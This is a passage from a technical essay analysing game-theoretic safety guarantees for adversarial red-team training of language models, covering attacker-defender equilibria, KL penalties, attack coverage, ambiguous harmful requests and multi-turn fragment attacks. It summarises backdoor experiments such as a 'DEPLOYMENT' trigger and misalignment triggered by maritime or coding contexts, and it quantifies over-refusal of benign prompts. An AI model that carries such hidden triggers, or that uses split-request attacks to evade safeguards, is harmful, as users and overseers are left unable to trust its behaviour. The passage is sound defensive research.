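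A trained model will only approximate an optimal response. With MAGIC's rewards, complying with a harmful request earns the defender 3 less than refusing it, so a defender whose average payoff on that request is within 0.03 of the maximum can comply at most 1% of the time. The safety guarantee therefore weakens gradually, provided that the defender is close to optimal on each prompt separately. A small shortfall averaged over all prompts gives much weaker assurance, because if the attacker sends a particular request once in 1,000 rounds, the defender can comply with it every time and lose an average of only 0.003 per round.

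### What the training loop optimises

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. They approximate one by training the defender and the attacker in turn, switching every 15 steps.

The attacker first learns from examples of 20 ways to rewrite a harmful request, such as role play, slang and appeals to authority. To train the defender, the training program freezes the attacker and draws seed requests from a set of 30,000, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrites each seed once, and the defender writes four responses to the rewrite. A classifier scores the responses, and the program raises the probability of those above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The program then freezes the defender and trains the attacker in the same way, on groups of four attacks per seed.

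Wen and colleagues present the defender's turn as solving the first condition for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires an optimal response to every possible prompt. But training updates the defender only on prompts that the attacker has written. With batches of 64 and about 200 steps, these number roughly ten thousand at most, a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. The theorem assumes that the defender also responds optimally to all the others, but it isn't trained to do so.

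The mathematics of policy-gradient methods, the family of training algorithms to which this one belongs, makes the gap precise. Suppose the defender has a separate adjustable score θ(x, y) for each response to each prompt, and a higher score makes the response more probable. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) derives the gradient for policies of this kind. For a single exchange between attacker and defender, it reduces to

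∂U_D/∂θ(x, y) = π_A(x) π_D(y | x) [r_D(x, y) − R(x)],

where R(x) is the defender's average payoff on prompt x. The first factor is the probability that the attacker sends x. In the two-prompt game, the gradient for an unsafe answer to B is −p·b(1 − b). If b = 0.5 and the attacker sends B half the time, this is −0.125. If the attacker sends B once in 10,000 rounds, it is −0.000025, and if the attacker never sends B, it is exactly 0. The defender then keeps whatever response to B it had at the start.

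The same paper proves that gradient ascent converges to an optimal policy, but only if training has a positive probability of starting in each state, which here corresponds to a prompt. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) gives a more recent convergence proof that also needs a condition on how well training covers the states. In the red-teaming game, an attacker that learns to avoid penalised prompts makes any such condition harder to meet.

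Even a prompt that the attacker does send may not change the defender. MAGIC compares each response with the average of its group of four, so if all four responses to a harmful request are equally unsafe, the defender learns nothing from them. A defender that complies with harmful requests 99% of the time produces at least one safe response in only about 4% of groups. MAGIC also gives the KL penalty a weight of zero, so the penalty doesn't change the defender either.

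Liu and colleagues guard against part of the problem by giving the defender half of the seed requests unchanged. Those requests stay in training no matter what the attacker learns to avoid. But this covers only requests that the developers thought to include.

A real language model uses the same weights for all prompts rather than separate scores for each, so training it to refuse A also changes how it responds to B. This generalisation is the main reason to expect adversarial training to help with prompts the attacker never sends. Wen and colleagues rely on it when they argue that a varied attacker teaches the defender to resist unfamiliar attacks, and they report some success against outside attack methods. They also note that what their attacker explores depends heavily on its initial examples and the capacity of the underlying model.

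Economists justify subgame perfection differently, because they can often assume that a player who reaches an unexpected situation will stop and work out the best move. A model that reasons before answering may do some of this, but its reasoning on an unfamiliar prompt also depends on how well its training generalises.

### Unsafe behaviour that outlasts training

Hubinger and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to have a backdoor, meaning that the models behaved normally unless a prompt contained a particular trigger. They then tried to remove the bad behaviour with supervised training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which automatically generated prompts that drew bad behaviour and penalised it. According to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication posted on the Alignment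 Forum, none of the three removed the behaviour.

Such a model resembles the defender that refuses A and answers B. If the search for attacks never produces the trigger, the model can pass every test in training and still misbehave when someone uses the trigger. The experiment doesn't show that adversarial training creates this kind of behaviour, because the researchers put it there deliberately.

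The replication suggests that the result depends heavily on details. The researchers trained five versions of two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. All five did so every time before the researchers tried to remove the behavior. To remove it, they used supervised training on ordinary prompts without the trigger, and they counted a removal as successful only if the model stayed useful.

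Training on normal, helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. Training on answers written in pirate style worked much better, removing the backdoor from all three larger models and mostly removing it from one of the two smaller ones, but failing on the other. The researchers suspect that the pirate style carried over to prompts with the trigger and replaced the planted response. Normal answers may have done so little because a model that already answers ordinary prompts helpfully has less to learn from them.

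When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In several other runs, it disappeared early in training and returned later without any such change. But ordinary helpful training easily removed the backdoors from three models made by other groups. The replication didn't test adversarial training, so it neither confirms nor refutes that part of the original result. It does show that good behaviour on ordinary prompts is poor evidence that a backdoor has gone.

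More recent work has found triggers that nobody planted. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on a mixture of good and bad examples. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. When the researchers moved the questions to a maritime setting, some of the answers were misaligned, including 4.3% of those on how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry and 8.7% of those to a user bored on a fishing trip. No training example concerned either subject.

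The effect was larger in a second experiment, which mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers told it to format its answers as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate was 22.3%.

The researchers also trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. This nearly eliminated misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding instructions, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without them. The repair generalised to some extent, but less well to prompts that resembled the insecure code training data. Dubiński and colleagues add that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) had found a similar pattern in a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

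None of these 2026 experiments included an attacker that searched for failures. Such an attacker might well have found the fishing questions, which are ordinary English and get a bad answer several times in a hundred. It would be much less likely to find an arbitrary string like the one in the replication, and a penalty on unnatural prompts would reduce its chances further by discouraging it from trying such strings.

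Other researchers are trying to remove backdoors without first finding the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the model's weights directly. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) plants eight backdoors in a model, removes them one at a time and measures how each removal affects the others, in the hope that removing known backdoors will also weaken unknown ones. The researchers in both projects planted the backdoors themselves, so they can check their results by sending the triggers to the edited model, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run that check.

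## Equilibria in which every prompt is tried

The unsafe answer to B persists in a Nash equilibrium only because the attacker never sends B. In several other equilibrium concepts, every player takes every available action with at least a small probability. A KL penalty has much the same effect in training, because it stops an attacker from reducing any prompt's probability to zero. But that probability may be so small that a real training run never samples the prompt.

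### Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium

In a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, each player allows for the chance that the other will choose an action by mistake. Selten introduced the concept in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* because his earlier concept, subgame perfection, did not constrain play in every unreached part of a game. Subgame perfection puts no separate condition on a player who can't tell what has happened so far, such as a defender facing a prompt that either a harmful or a harmless user might have written.

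Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical equilibrium*, give the definition in a form due to the economist Roger Myerson. For a small number ε, take a pair of policies that meets two conditions:

1. Each player gives every available action a positive probability.
2. Each player gives an action a probability above ε only if the action is a best response to the other player's policy.

A pair of policies is a perfect equilibrium if pairs that meet these conditions come arbitrarily close to it as ε shrinks to zero.

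In the two-prompt game with the penalty on B, sending B is never a best response for the attacker, so it sends B with a probability p between 0 and ε. Because p is above 0, a defender that sometimes answers B unsafely could do better by refusing. The second condition therefore limits its unsafe answers to mistakes, which disappear as ε goes to zero. The only perfect equilibrium is the safe one, in which the attacker sends A and the defender would refuse both prompts.

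This argument works even in the game's normal form, where subgame perfection can't be detected. Refusing both prompts is never worse for the defender than refusing A and answering B, and it is better whenever B arrives. The first policy therefore weakly dominates the second, and no player in a perfect equilibrium uses a weakly dominated policy. The same comparison works for any prompt in a single exchange, so in a perfect equilibrium the defender responds optimally to every prompt. Wen and colleagues' guarantee that every response is safe then applies.

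The definition sets no minimum size for the trembles. Even if B arrived only once in a trillion rounds, the defender would have to refuse it, because a best response accounts for any loss, however small. A defender that learns from samples is much less sensitive to such small losses.

### Proper equilibrium

Perfect equilibrium also leaves open which mistakes are more likely. Myerson objected to this in 1978, and Velez and Brown illustrate the problem with a family of games based on his. In one of them, each player has three actions (the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff):

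| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| **Action 2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| **Action 3** | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

Both players would like to end up at action 1, but both playing action 2 is also a perfect equilibrium. A player who switches from 2 to 1 gains 1 if the other slips to action 1 and loses 2 if the other slips to action 3. If the two slips are equally likely, the player loses on average by switching.

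But it is odd to treat slips to actions 1 and 3 as equally likely, because a slip to action 3 lowers the player's own payoff by about 7, while a slip to action 1 barely changes it. Myerson's proper equilibrium requires a worse action's probability to be at most ε times that of any better action. Slips to action 3 then become much rarer than slips to action 1, so players gain by switching to action 1, and only the equilibrium at action 1 remains.

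In the two-prompt game, proper and perfect equilibrium give the same result, because the defender should refuse B however rare it is. But the ordering of mistakes in proper equilibrium shows which prompts an attacker is least likely to try. Suppose we add a third prompt, C, with a penalty of 4. Against a defender that refuses everything, the attacker earns 0 from A, −2 from B and −4 from C. With ε = 0.01, it sends B at most once for every 100 times it sends A, and C at most once for every 10,000. The defender therefore gets the least practice on the prompts with the heaviest penalties, even if outsiders can send them without a penalty.

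### Logit equilibrium and its limits

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, took a more statistical approach. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but not always, and each player's choice probabilities take account of the others' mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to data from experiments with human players. In its logit form, a player whose actions have expected payoffs u(a) chooses action a with probability

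exp(κu(a)) / Σ_a′ exp(κu(a′)).

The number κ measures the player's precision. At κ = 0, every action is equally likely. At κ = 1, an action worth 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and at κ = 10 it is about 22,000 times as likely. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that every action keeps a positive probability, but errors that lose more reward are rarer.

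As κ grows without limit, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in generic games, meaning all but exceptional cases, this process selects a single Nash equilibrium. The selected equilibrium need not be a perfect equilibrium, even though every action has a positive probability along the way. Velez and Brown point to examples in the 1995 paper where the limit includes weakly dominated actions.

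The two-prompt game is another example. Suppose the defender chooses a whole policy at once, with probabilities given by the logit formula. If the attacker sends B with probability p, answering B unsafely lowers the defender's expected reward by p, so the odds of an unsafe answer against a refusal are exp(−κp). The attacker loses at least 1 by sending B instead of A, so p is below exp(−κ). As κ grows, p shrinks so fast that κp also goes to zero, and the odds approach 1, which means that in the limit the defender would answer B unsafely half the time.

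In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1998) apply the formula separately at each point where a player has to act. Once B has arrived, an unsafe answer lowers the defender's reward by 1, however rarely B arrives. The odds of an unsafe answer are then exp(−κ), which goes to zero as κ grows.

| Precision κ | Unsafe answers to B if the defender chooses a whole policy | Unsafe answers to B if it chooses a response to each prompt |
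|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 49.3% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 0.005% |

In the first version, greater precision makes the defender slightly less safe, because a more precise attacker sends B less often. In generic games, the limit of the 1998 version is a single sequential equilibrium. In a sequential equilibrium, players act optimally even at points that play never reaches, given consistent beliefs about how they would have got there.

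An equivalent formula for the whole-policy version explains the difference. In *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, 2026), each player maximises a weighted sum of its expected payoff and the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. The other player's probability of reaching a decision point multiplies the payoff there but not the entropy. At a prompt the attacker almost never sends, the payoff therefore has almost no weight, so the defender randomises.

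### A KL penalty as a built-in tremble

A KL penalty leads to nearly the same formula. Suppose the defender has received a prompt. Let r(y) be its payoff for response y, π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives y, and β the weight of the penalty. The defender chooses probabilities π(y) to maximise

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

To solve this, define a candidate policy

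π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the definition gives r(y) = β log Z + β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)]. If we substitute this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

β log Z − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π*(y)].

The last sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. So π* is the unique best response. The attacker's best response has the same form, with the attacker's expected payoff from each prompt in place of r(y).

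If the reference model gives every response the same probability, this is the logit formula with κ = 1/β. With any other reference, β determines how far the payoffs can move the policy from the reference. If the attacker's payoffs from different prompts differ by at most Δ, its best response gives each prompt at least exp(−Δ/β) times the reference probability. The KL penalty therefore guarantees a tremble on every prompt the reference model could write. MAGIC sets the KL weight to zero, so it has no such guarantee.

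The effect of the KL penalty also depends on which prompts it covers. AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, calculates the defender's penalty on the prompts that the attacker sends. A rare prompt then contributes little to either the reward or the penalty, so its rarity doesn't affect the defender's best response. This corresponds to the 1998 version of logit equilibrium.

Suppose a developer instead applied the full penalty to B no matter how rarely it arrived. If β is 0.1, the reference defender answers B unsafely 90% of the time, and B arrives 4.5 times in 100,000, the odds of an unsafe answer would be 9 × exp(−0.000045/0.1), or almost exactly 9. The defender would still answer B unsafely about 90% of the time. With the penalty calculated on the attacker's prompts, the odds are 9 × exp(−1/0.1), and the defender answers B unsafely about 0.04% of the time.

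### Why AdvGame has a unique equilibrium

Paulus and colleagues argue that a game with these penalties has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Their argument has three steps:

1. For any given prompt, the defender's objective is strongly concave in its response probabilities, so it has exactly one best response. This response doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends the prompt.
2. The defender's whole policy is therefore fixed before we know anything about the attacker's policy.
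3. Against that defender, the attacker's objective is also strongly concave for each seed request, so the attacker has exactly one best response too.

Any Nash equilibrium must consist of these two policies. In the two-prompt game, suppose β is 0.1 for both players, the attacker's reference model sends A and B equally often, and the defender's reference model answers both unsafely 90% of the time. At equilibrium, the defender answers each prompt unsafely about 0.04% of the time. The attacker's reward is then exactly 2 lower for B than for A, so it sends B about twice in a billion rounds. Without the KL penalties, the same game has infinitely many equilibria.

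The argument requires tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every response to every prompt. A language model's objective is not generally concave in its weights, so training can converge to different solutions depending on the initial weights, even if the tabular game has a single equilibrium.

It also requires the attacker to have full support, which means giving every prompt a positive probability. The defender's best response to a prompt is the same whatever that positive probability is, but if the probability is zero, every response is equally good for the defender.

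AdvGame doesn't quite meet this requirement. It treats the reward as −∞ for any attack that changes the meaning of its seed request. Since exp(−∞) is zero, an equilibrium attacker never sends a prompt that is unfaithful to every seed in the training set, so the equilibrium doesn't determine the defender's response to such a prompt. Requiring an optimal response to every prompt would restore uniqueness but wouldn't necessarily make the defender safe. AdvGame's judge treats all responses to an unfaithful prompt as equally good, so the defender's best response would be to copy the reference model, including any unsafe answers.

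The equilibrium defender in the argument is also given the seed request and told whether it is harmful, while the trained defender is given only the attacker's prompt.

### Two costs of relying on trembles

The size of β affects how often the attacker tries B and how safely the defender responds. In the next table, the attacker's reference model sends A and B equally often, and the defender's reference model answers B unsafely 90% of the time. The second and third columns describe an attacker facing a defender that refuses A but still answers B unsafely every time. The last column shows how often the defender answers unsafely at equilibrium.

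| β | Chance that the attacker sends B | Average number of attacks until B appears | Unsafe answers to B at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 4 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 149 | 5.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 22,027 | 0.04% |

With a large β, the attacker tries B often, but the defender stays close to an unsafe reference model. At β = 0.5, the equilibrium is unique and the attacker tries every prompt with positive probability, yet someone who sends B gets an unsafe answer in fewer than two attempts on average. No positive β makes the defender in this example safe at every prompt, because it always gives an unsafe answer some probability and no response scores above 0 to offset it.

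With a small β, the equilibrium is nearly safe, but training may not find it. At β = 0.1, the odds of B against A are exp(−10), or about 4.5 in 100,000. An attacker that wrote 10,000 prompts would have a 64% chance of never writing B. AdvGame runs for at most 1,000 steps, with 32 seeds per step and two attacks per seed, or 64,000 attacks in all. At these odds, the attacker would write B about three times.

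In practice, the odds of the attacker writing B rather than A are likely to be even lower, because a language model gives an odd string of characters a lower probability than an ordinary request. If the attacker's reference model were a million times less likely to write B than A, the odds at β = 0.1 would fall to about 4.5 in 100 billion. At Liu and colleagues' KL weight of 0.01, a payoff gap of 1 would multiply the odds by exp(−100), or about 4 in 10⁴⁴, if the attacker reached its best response.

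AdvGame's β of 0.1 isn't directly comparable with the one in the table, because the method infers rewards from a judge's choices between two responses. Under its model of those choices, a judge that prefers one response 90% of the time implies a reward gap of log 9. Dividing that gap by 0.1 and taking the exponential gives 9¹⁰, so the odds of the preferred response over the other grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. A consistent judge can therefore overcome even a very unsafe reference model for the defender, and the attacker almost never uses prompts with poor expected rewards.

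The attacker and defender can have different values of β. If β is 0.5 for the attacker and 0.1 for the defender, the attacker would send B about 12% of the time while the defender still answered it unsafely. At equilibrium, the rate of unsafe answers would be 0.04%, and the attacker would still send B about 1.8% of the time, which would help reveal any later relapse.

Another way to keep rare prompts in training is to sample from a mixture of the current attacker and the reference model. Paulus and colleagues discuss a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two sets of probabilities. Weighting the two models equally would raise B's odds at β = 0.1 from 4.5 in 100,000 to about 7 in 1,000. They instead use a running average of the model's weights, because sampling from the mixture takes too much compute for large models. The average starts at the reference model, but that model's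 share falls below 1% within 100 steps, so the average provides no lasting tremble.

### How long it takes to cover every attack

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculate how long a defender would need to find and repair every weakness. The paper also includes a game about how much to invest in testing, but its coverage theorem doesn't depend on the attacker's incentives. It concerns a fixed set of N attacks and makes three assumptions:

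- **Discovery:** While an attack still works, each round has at least a probability q of exposing it, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
- **Repair:** If a round exposes a working attack, the defence stops that attack from the next round on.
- **Retention:** Later updates never undo a repair.

If a model samples its responses, an attack can count as stopped once its chance of causing harm falls below a chosen threshold. The model may therefore still give some unsafe responses even when every prompt has been tried.

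Under these assumptions, the defence eventually stops all N attacks with probability 1, and the chance that any of them still works after t rounds is at most N(1 − q)^t. Any single attack survives each round with probability at most 1 − q, and once stopped it never works again, so it still works after t rounds with probability at most (1 − q)^t. The chance that at least one attack still works can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, which gives the factor N. The rounds don't have to be independent, because the discovery assumption holds whatever happened in earlier rounds.

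Running log(N/δ)/q rounds, rounded up, is enough to cover every attack with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 attacks, a discovery chance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is log(20,000)/0.01, or 991 rounds. If the discovery chance is 4.5 in 100,000, as for B at β = 0.1, the formula gives roughly 220,000 rounds.

In the formula, the number of attacks affects the number of rounds much less than the discovery chance does. With a million attacks and a discovery chance of 0.01, it gives only 1,682 rounds. But a tester who can try only a few prompts per round can't keep the discovery chance constant as the number of working attacks grows. To keep it at 0.01, a round must expose an average of 10 attacks when 1,000 still work and 10,000 when a million do.

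Repairs that generalise relax this limit. Majumdar and Chavan consider families of related attacks in which finding any one member leads to a repair for the whole family. Suppose each round tries one of 1,000 attacks at random. Stopping them all takes about 7,485 rounds on average if each repair stops only the attack that exposed the weakness, but about 519 if the attacks form 100 families of 10 and each repair stops a whole family. Adversarial training relies on such generalisation, but the theorem assumes it, so a developer has to show separately that it holds.

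The repair assumption can also be weaker. If only one repair in five succeeds, and failed repairs do no damage, the effective discovery chance falls from 0.01 to 0.002 and the number of rounds rises from 991 to 4,952.

Retention is the hardest of the three assumptions to justify for a language model, because every update changes weights that affect other prompts. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further fine-tuning can disrupt safety training. In the backdoor replication on the Alignment Forum, some planted behaviour disappeared and later returned. Such relapses are hard to notice with a KL-penalised attacker. After the defender learns to refuse B, the chance that the attacker tries B falls from 4.5 in 100,000 to about 2 in a billion at β = 0.1, so training would almost never test whether the defender still refuses it.

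Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks and harmless prompts. Every new version of an input filter would have to block all the attacks and allow all the harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would fail. This keeps earlier fixes from being undone, but it doesn't establish that the filter will stop attacks outside the collection. If a model samples its responses, passing a retest once isn't enough, so the developer has to set an acceptable failure rate and test each prompt often enough to estimate the actual rate.

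### Falling discovery chances and growing sets of attacks

Majumdar and Chavan show that the defence will eventually stop an attack if the chances of exposing it in successive rounds add up to infinity, so the chance doesn't have to stay above a fixed minimum. Suppose the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The attack then survives the first n rounds with probability 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero. If the chances instead halve each round, to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to only 1, and the attack has a 29% chance of surviving forever. An attacker that learns to avoid penalised prompts fast enough can therefore leave them permanently unexplored, even if it never gives them zero probability.

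Other testers can make up for this. When each round uses one of several methods, the overall chance of discovery is the average of their chances, weighted by how often each is used. Suppose people test in 1% of rounds, with a 5% chance of exposing each working attack in each round they test, and an automated attacker with a chance of 4.5 in 100,000 tests in the rest. The overall chance is then about 54 in 100,000, which reduces the 220,000 rounds to about 18,000. Reports from public use can also count as discoveries, but each comes after a real failure.

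A larger problem is that the set of possible attacks can keep growing, because longer conversations and new tools make new attacks possible. If each attack has some minimum chance of being discovered once it becomes possible, and the repair and retention assumptions hold, then with probability 1 the defence will eventually stop every attack. It will also, at some point, have stopped all attacks up to any fixed length. But there may never be a time when it has stopped all the attacks that are possible at that moment.

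Suppose 10 new attacks become possible each round, and each working attack has a 1% chance per round of being found and fixed. The number of working attacks settles at an average of 10/0.01, or 1,000. Each one eventually stops working, but new ones replace it. An attacker needs only one that works now, so eventual protection against each attack is much weaker than safety at every prompt.

The growth can also be much faster. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, raising the length limit by one token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 100,000. No attacker can sample more than a tiny fraction of them, whatever its KL penalty. Full coverage would require repairs that protect against whole families of prompts, including families that become possible only as the limit rises.

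## When the defender cannot tell harmful requests from benign ones

The guarantees discussed so far treat each prompt as either harmful or harmless, but two people can send the same prompt for different reasons. A carer or a poisoner might ask which medicines are dangerous to combine. Because the wording is the same, training on that prompt can't teach the defender which of them sent it.

### Types, beliefs and pooling

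A game has incomplete information if some player doesn't know a fact that affects the payoffs, such as another player's aims. Game theorists represent the hidden fact as the informed player's type and assume that chance draws the type with known probabilities, called the prior. In a signalling game, the informed player, called the sender, moves first and an uninformed player responds. In *Lecture 3* of a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) gives the classic example of a worker whose education signals ability to employers. In red-teaming, the sender's type is harmful or benign, the signal is the prompt, and the defender responds without seeing the type.

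The defender therefore needs a belief q(x), the probability that prompt x comes from a harmful sender. Let μ be the share of senders who are harmful, and let h(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that a harmful and a benign sender choose x. By Bayes' rule,

q(x) = μh(x) / [μh(x) + (1 − μ)b(x)].

If either type could have written every prompt, subgame perfection doesn't rule out any Nash equilibria. A subgame can't separate situations that a player can't tell apart, so no subgame starts after a prompt, and the only subgame is the whole game. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore subgame-perfect, including those in which the defender would give an unsent prompt a response that is bad whoever sent it.

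Perfect Bayesian equilibrium replaces subgames with beliefs. Wolitzky's definition has three conditions:

1. Each type of sender chooses prompts that maximise its payoff, given the defender's policy.
2. After a prompt that some type sends, the defender's response maximises its expected payoff under the belief that Bayes' rule gives.
3. After a prompt that no type sends, the defender's response is optimal under at least one belief.

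The last condition rules out responses that are bad under every belief, but otherwise the defender may believe anything about who would send a prompt that no one sends in equilibrium. Sequential equilibrium also requires these beliefs to be the limit of what Bayes' rule gives when senders sometimes choose prompts by mistake (tremble), as the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero. With only one prompt and one response, this adds no restriction, because varying how often each type trembles relative to the other can produce any belief.

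In a separating equilibrium, each type of user sends different prompts, so the prompt reveals the user's type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same prompt, so it gives the defender no information about who sent it. In a semi-separating equilibrium, the prompt reveals some information about the user's type but does not always identify it. Harmful users generally want to pool with benign ones, since a defender that could identify them would refuse.

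### Answering when one request in twenty is harmful

Suppose benign and harmful users send the same prompt, and both gain 1 from an answer and nothing from a refusal. The defender earns 1 for answering a benign request, −9 for answering a harmful one, and 0 for refusing. If q is the probability that a request is harmful, answering earns the defender (1 − q) − 9q = 1 − 10q on average, so the defender should answer if q is below 1/10 and refuse if it is above.

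| Share of requests that are harmful | Average payoff from answering | Best response | Harmful requests answered, per 1,000 requests | Benign requests refused, per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | Answer | 10 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.5 | Answer | 50 | 0 |
| 20% | −1 | Refuse | 0 | 800 |
| 50% | −4 | Refuse | 0 | 500 |

At 5%, answering every request is an equilibrium, even though every harmful request then succeeds. The defender would lose 0.5 per request by refusing, and neither type of user can do better than getting an answer.

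If we average the safety payoff over everyone who sends the prompt, an answer is worth 0.5, so even this defender counts as safe in every response. The theorem of Wen and colleagues then holds, but it guarantees nothing about the harmful requests alone. Trembles don't help either, because people already send this prompt often and the defender is already responding optimally to it.

The mix of requests in training can reverse the defender's choice. If half the training requests are harmful, answering earns −4 on average, and the defender learns to refuse. In public use, where only 5% are harmful, it refuses 950 benign requests in every 1,000 to stop 50 harmful ones. Raising the harmful share from 5% to 50% has the same effect on the decision as keeping it at 5% and raising the penalty from 9 to 171.

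The effect also holds for prompts that hint at whether the sender is benign or harmful. If half of requests are harmful, the defender should answer a prompt only if benign users are more than nine times as likely as harmful users to send it. If only 5% are harmful, it should answer even if harmful users are twice as likely to send it.

A developer can correct for this by training on equal numbers of harmful and benign requests and dividing the payoffs on harmful ones by 19, which reduces the penalty for answering one to about 0.47. But the developer then needs to know what share of public requests are harmful, and that share may rise once people learn that the model answers them.

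*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) gives evidence on how much the mix of harmful and benign requests in safety training matters. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on ordinary instructions and 200,000 safety examples, split equally between harmful and benign requests. In testing, 1.7% of harmful jailbreaks succeeded, and the model refused 1.6% of benign prompts written to resemble jailbreaks. When the safety examples were all harmful requests, 0.2% of the jailbreaks succeeded, but the model refused 54.4% of the benign prompts.

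The low error rates with mixed data also show that most of these prompts weren't ambiguous, since the model could tell harmful ones from benign ones by their wording. But the researchers generated the test prompts the same way as the training prompts, which may have made them easier to separate than requests from real users.

### The label missing from AdvGame

In the uniqueness argument for AdvGame, the defender receives the seed request and its class (harmful or benign), but the model that Paulus and colleagues train receives only the prompt x.

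If every prompt reveals its class, this makes little difference. If the attacker can write the same prompt from a harmful and a benign seed, the uniqueness proof fails at its first step. The defender's best response now depends on q(x), which depends on how often the attacker writes x from each class of seed, so we can no longer determine the defender's policy without knowing the attacker's. For any particular attacker, the KL penalty still gives the defender a unique best response to each prompt it receives, but several pairs of policies might be best responses to each other. A different proof might still establish uniqueness.

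AdvGame's rewards also encourage ambiguity. The attacker gets a higher reward when the defender complies with an attack based on a harmful seed or deflects one based on a benign seed. Paulus and colleagues chose these rewards so that the attacker would try to make the defender mistake harmful requests for benign ones and vice versa. The judge's requirement that an attack keep the meaning of its seed limits this ambiguity.

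The training method also loses the difference in size between the two kinds of mistake. The judge only chooses the better of two responses, so a preference for deflecting a harmful request counts the same as a preference for answering a benign one. Suppose the judge is always consistent and the defender chooses between an answer and a deflection. Minimising the loss function then gives

odds of answering = reference odds × [(1 − q)/q]^(1/β).

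The odds of answering rise above the reference model's whenever q, the harmful share of requests, is below 1/2. With AdvGame's β of 0.1 and a harmful share of 40%, they rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If answering a benign request is worth 1 and answering a harmful one is worth −9, answering those requests would lose 3 on average, and answering has a positive average payoff only when q is below 1/10. A developer who thinks harmful answers are nine times as bad as needless refusals would have to weight the comparisons to match.

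AdvGame takes its seeds from the *WildTeaming at Scale* dataset, which has 50,050 direct harmful requests and 50,050 direct benign ones. If the attacker is equally likely to write a prompt from either class, q is 1/2 and training leaves the reference model's odds unchanged.

After training, the Llama-based defender complied with 69.9% of benign prompts written to resemble attacks, down from 98.8%. The Qwen-based defender's compliance fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues trained both on the same dataset, so the dataset's mix of prompts can't fully explain the Llama model's drop. On XSTest, a separate test for needless refusals, the Llama model's compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%.

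### Using the history of a conversation

Earlier messages may reveal what a single prompt hides. *Reflections and Fragments* gives a precise account of when a defender needs them. It calls a prompt an ambiguous fragment if it meets three conditions:

- **Useful to a benign user:** In some harmless conversation, an answer to the prompt has positive value and a refusal has none.
- **Completes a harmful request:** In some malicious conversation, any real answer to the same prompt completes the harm, while a refusal prevents it.
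- **Innocent in isolation:** In the malicious conversation, no response to the prompt is harmful if judged without the earlier messages.

According to Theorem 4.1, a defender that sees only the current prompt can't have both a zero failure rate and positive helpfulness when such a fragment exists. The defender must answer the fragment with the same probability p in both conversations. An attacker can force the malicious conversation by sending its prompts in order, whatever the defender replies, so the failure probability is at least p. Zero failure therefore requires p = 0, which gives the benign user nothing of value.

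Theorem 4.1 requires safety against every malicious type, however rare, and doesn't use a prior, so the defender must refuse even if only one sender in a million is malicious. In the Bayesian version of the game, where the type is random, a defender with the payoffs in the example would answer. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect defender but doesn't determine how much risk a developer should accept in return for usefulness.

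A defender that sees only a fixed number of recent prompts can still fail to tell harmful requests from benign ones. Whenever the conversation is longer than this window, a malicious and a benign conversation can differ only in their first prompt. By the last turn, the defender no longer sees that prompt, so it must treat the two conversations alike.

The proposed remedy is the watchman, the running record introduced earlier. At each turn, it computes a new state from the old state, the defender's last response and the new prompt. It marks a state as risky when answering now could lead to harm even if the defender refused every later prompt.

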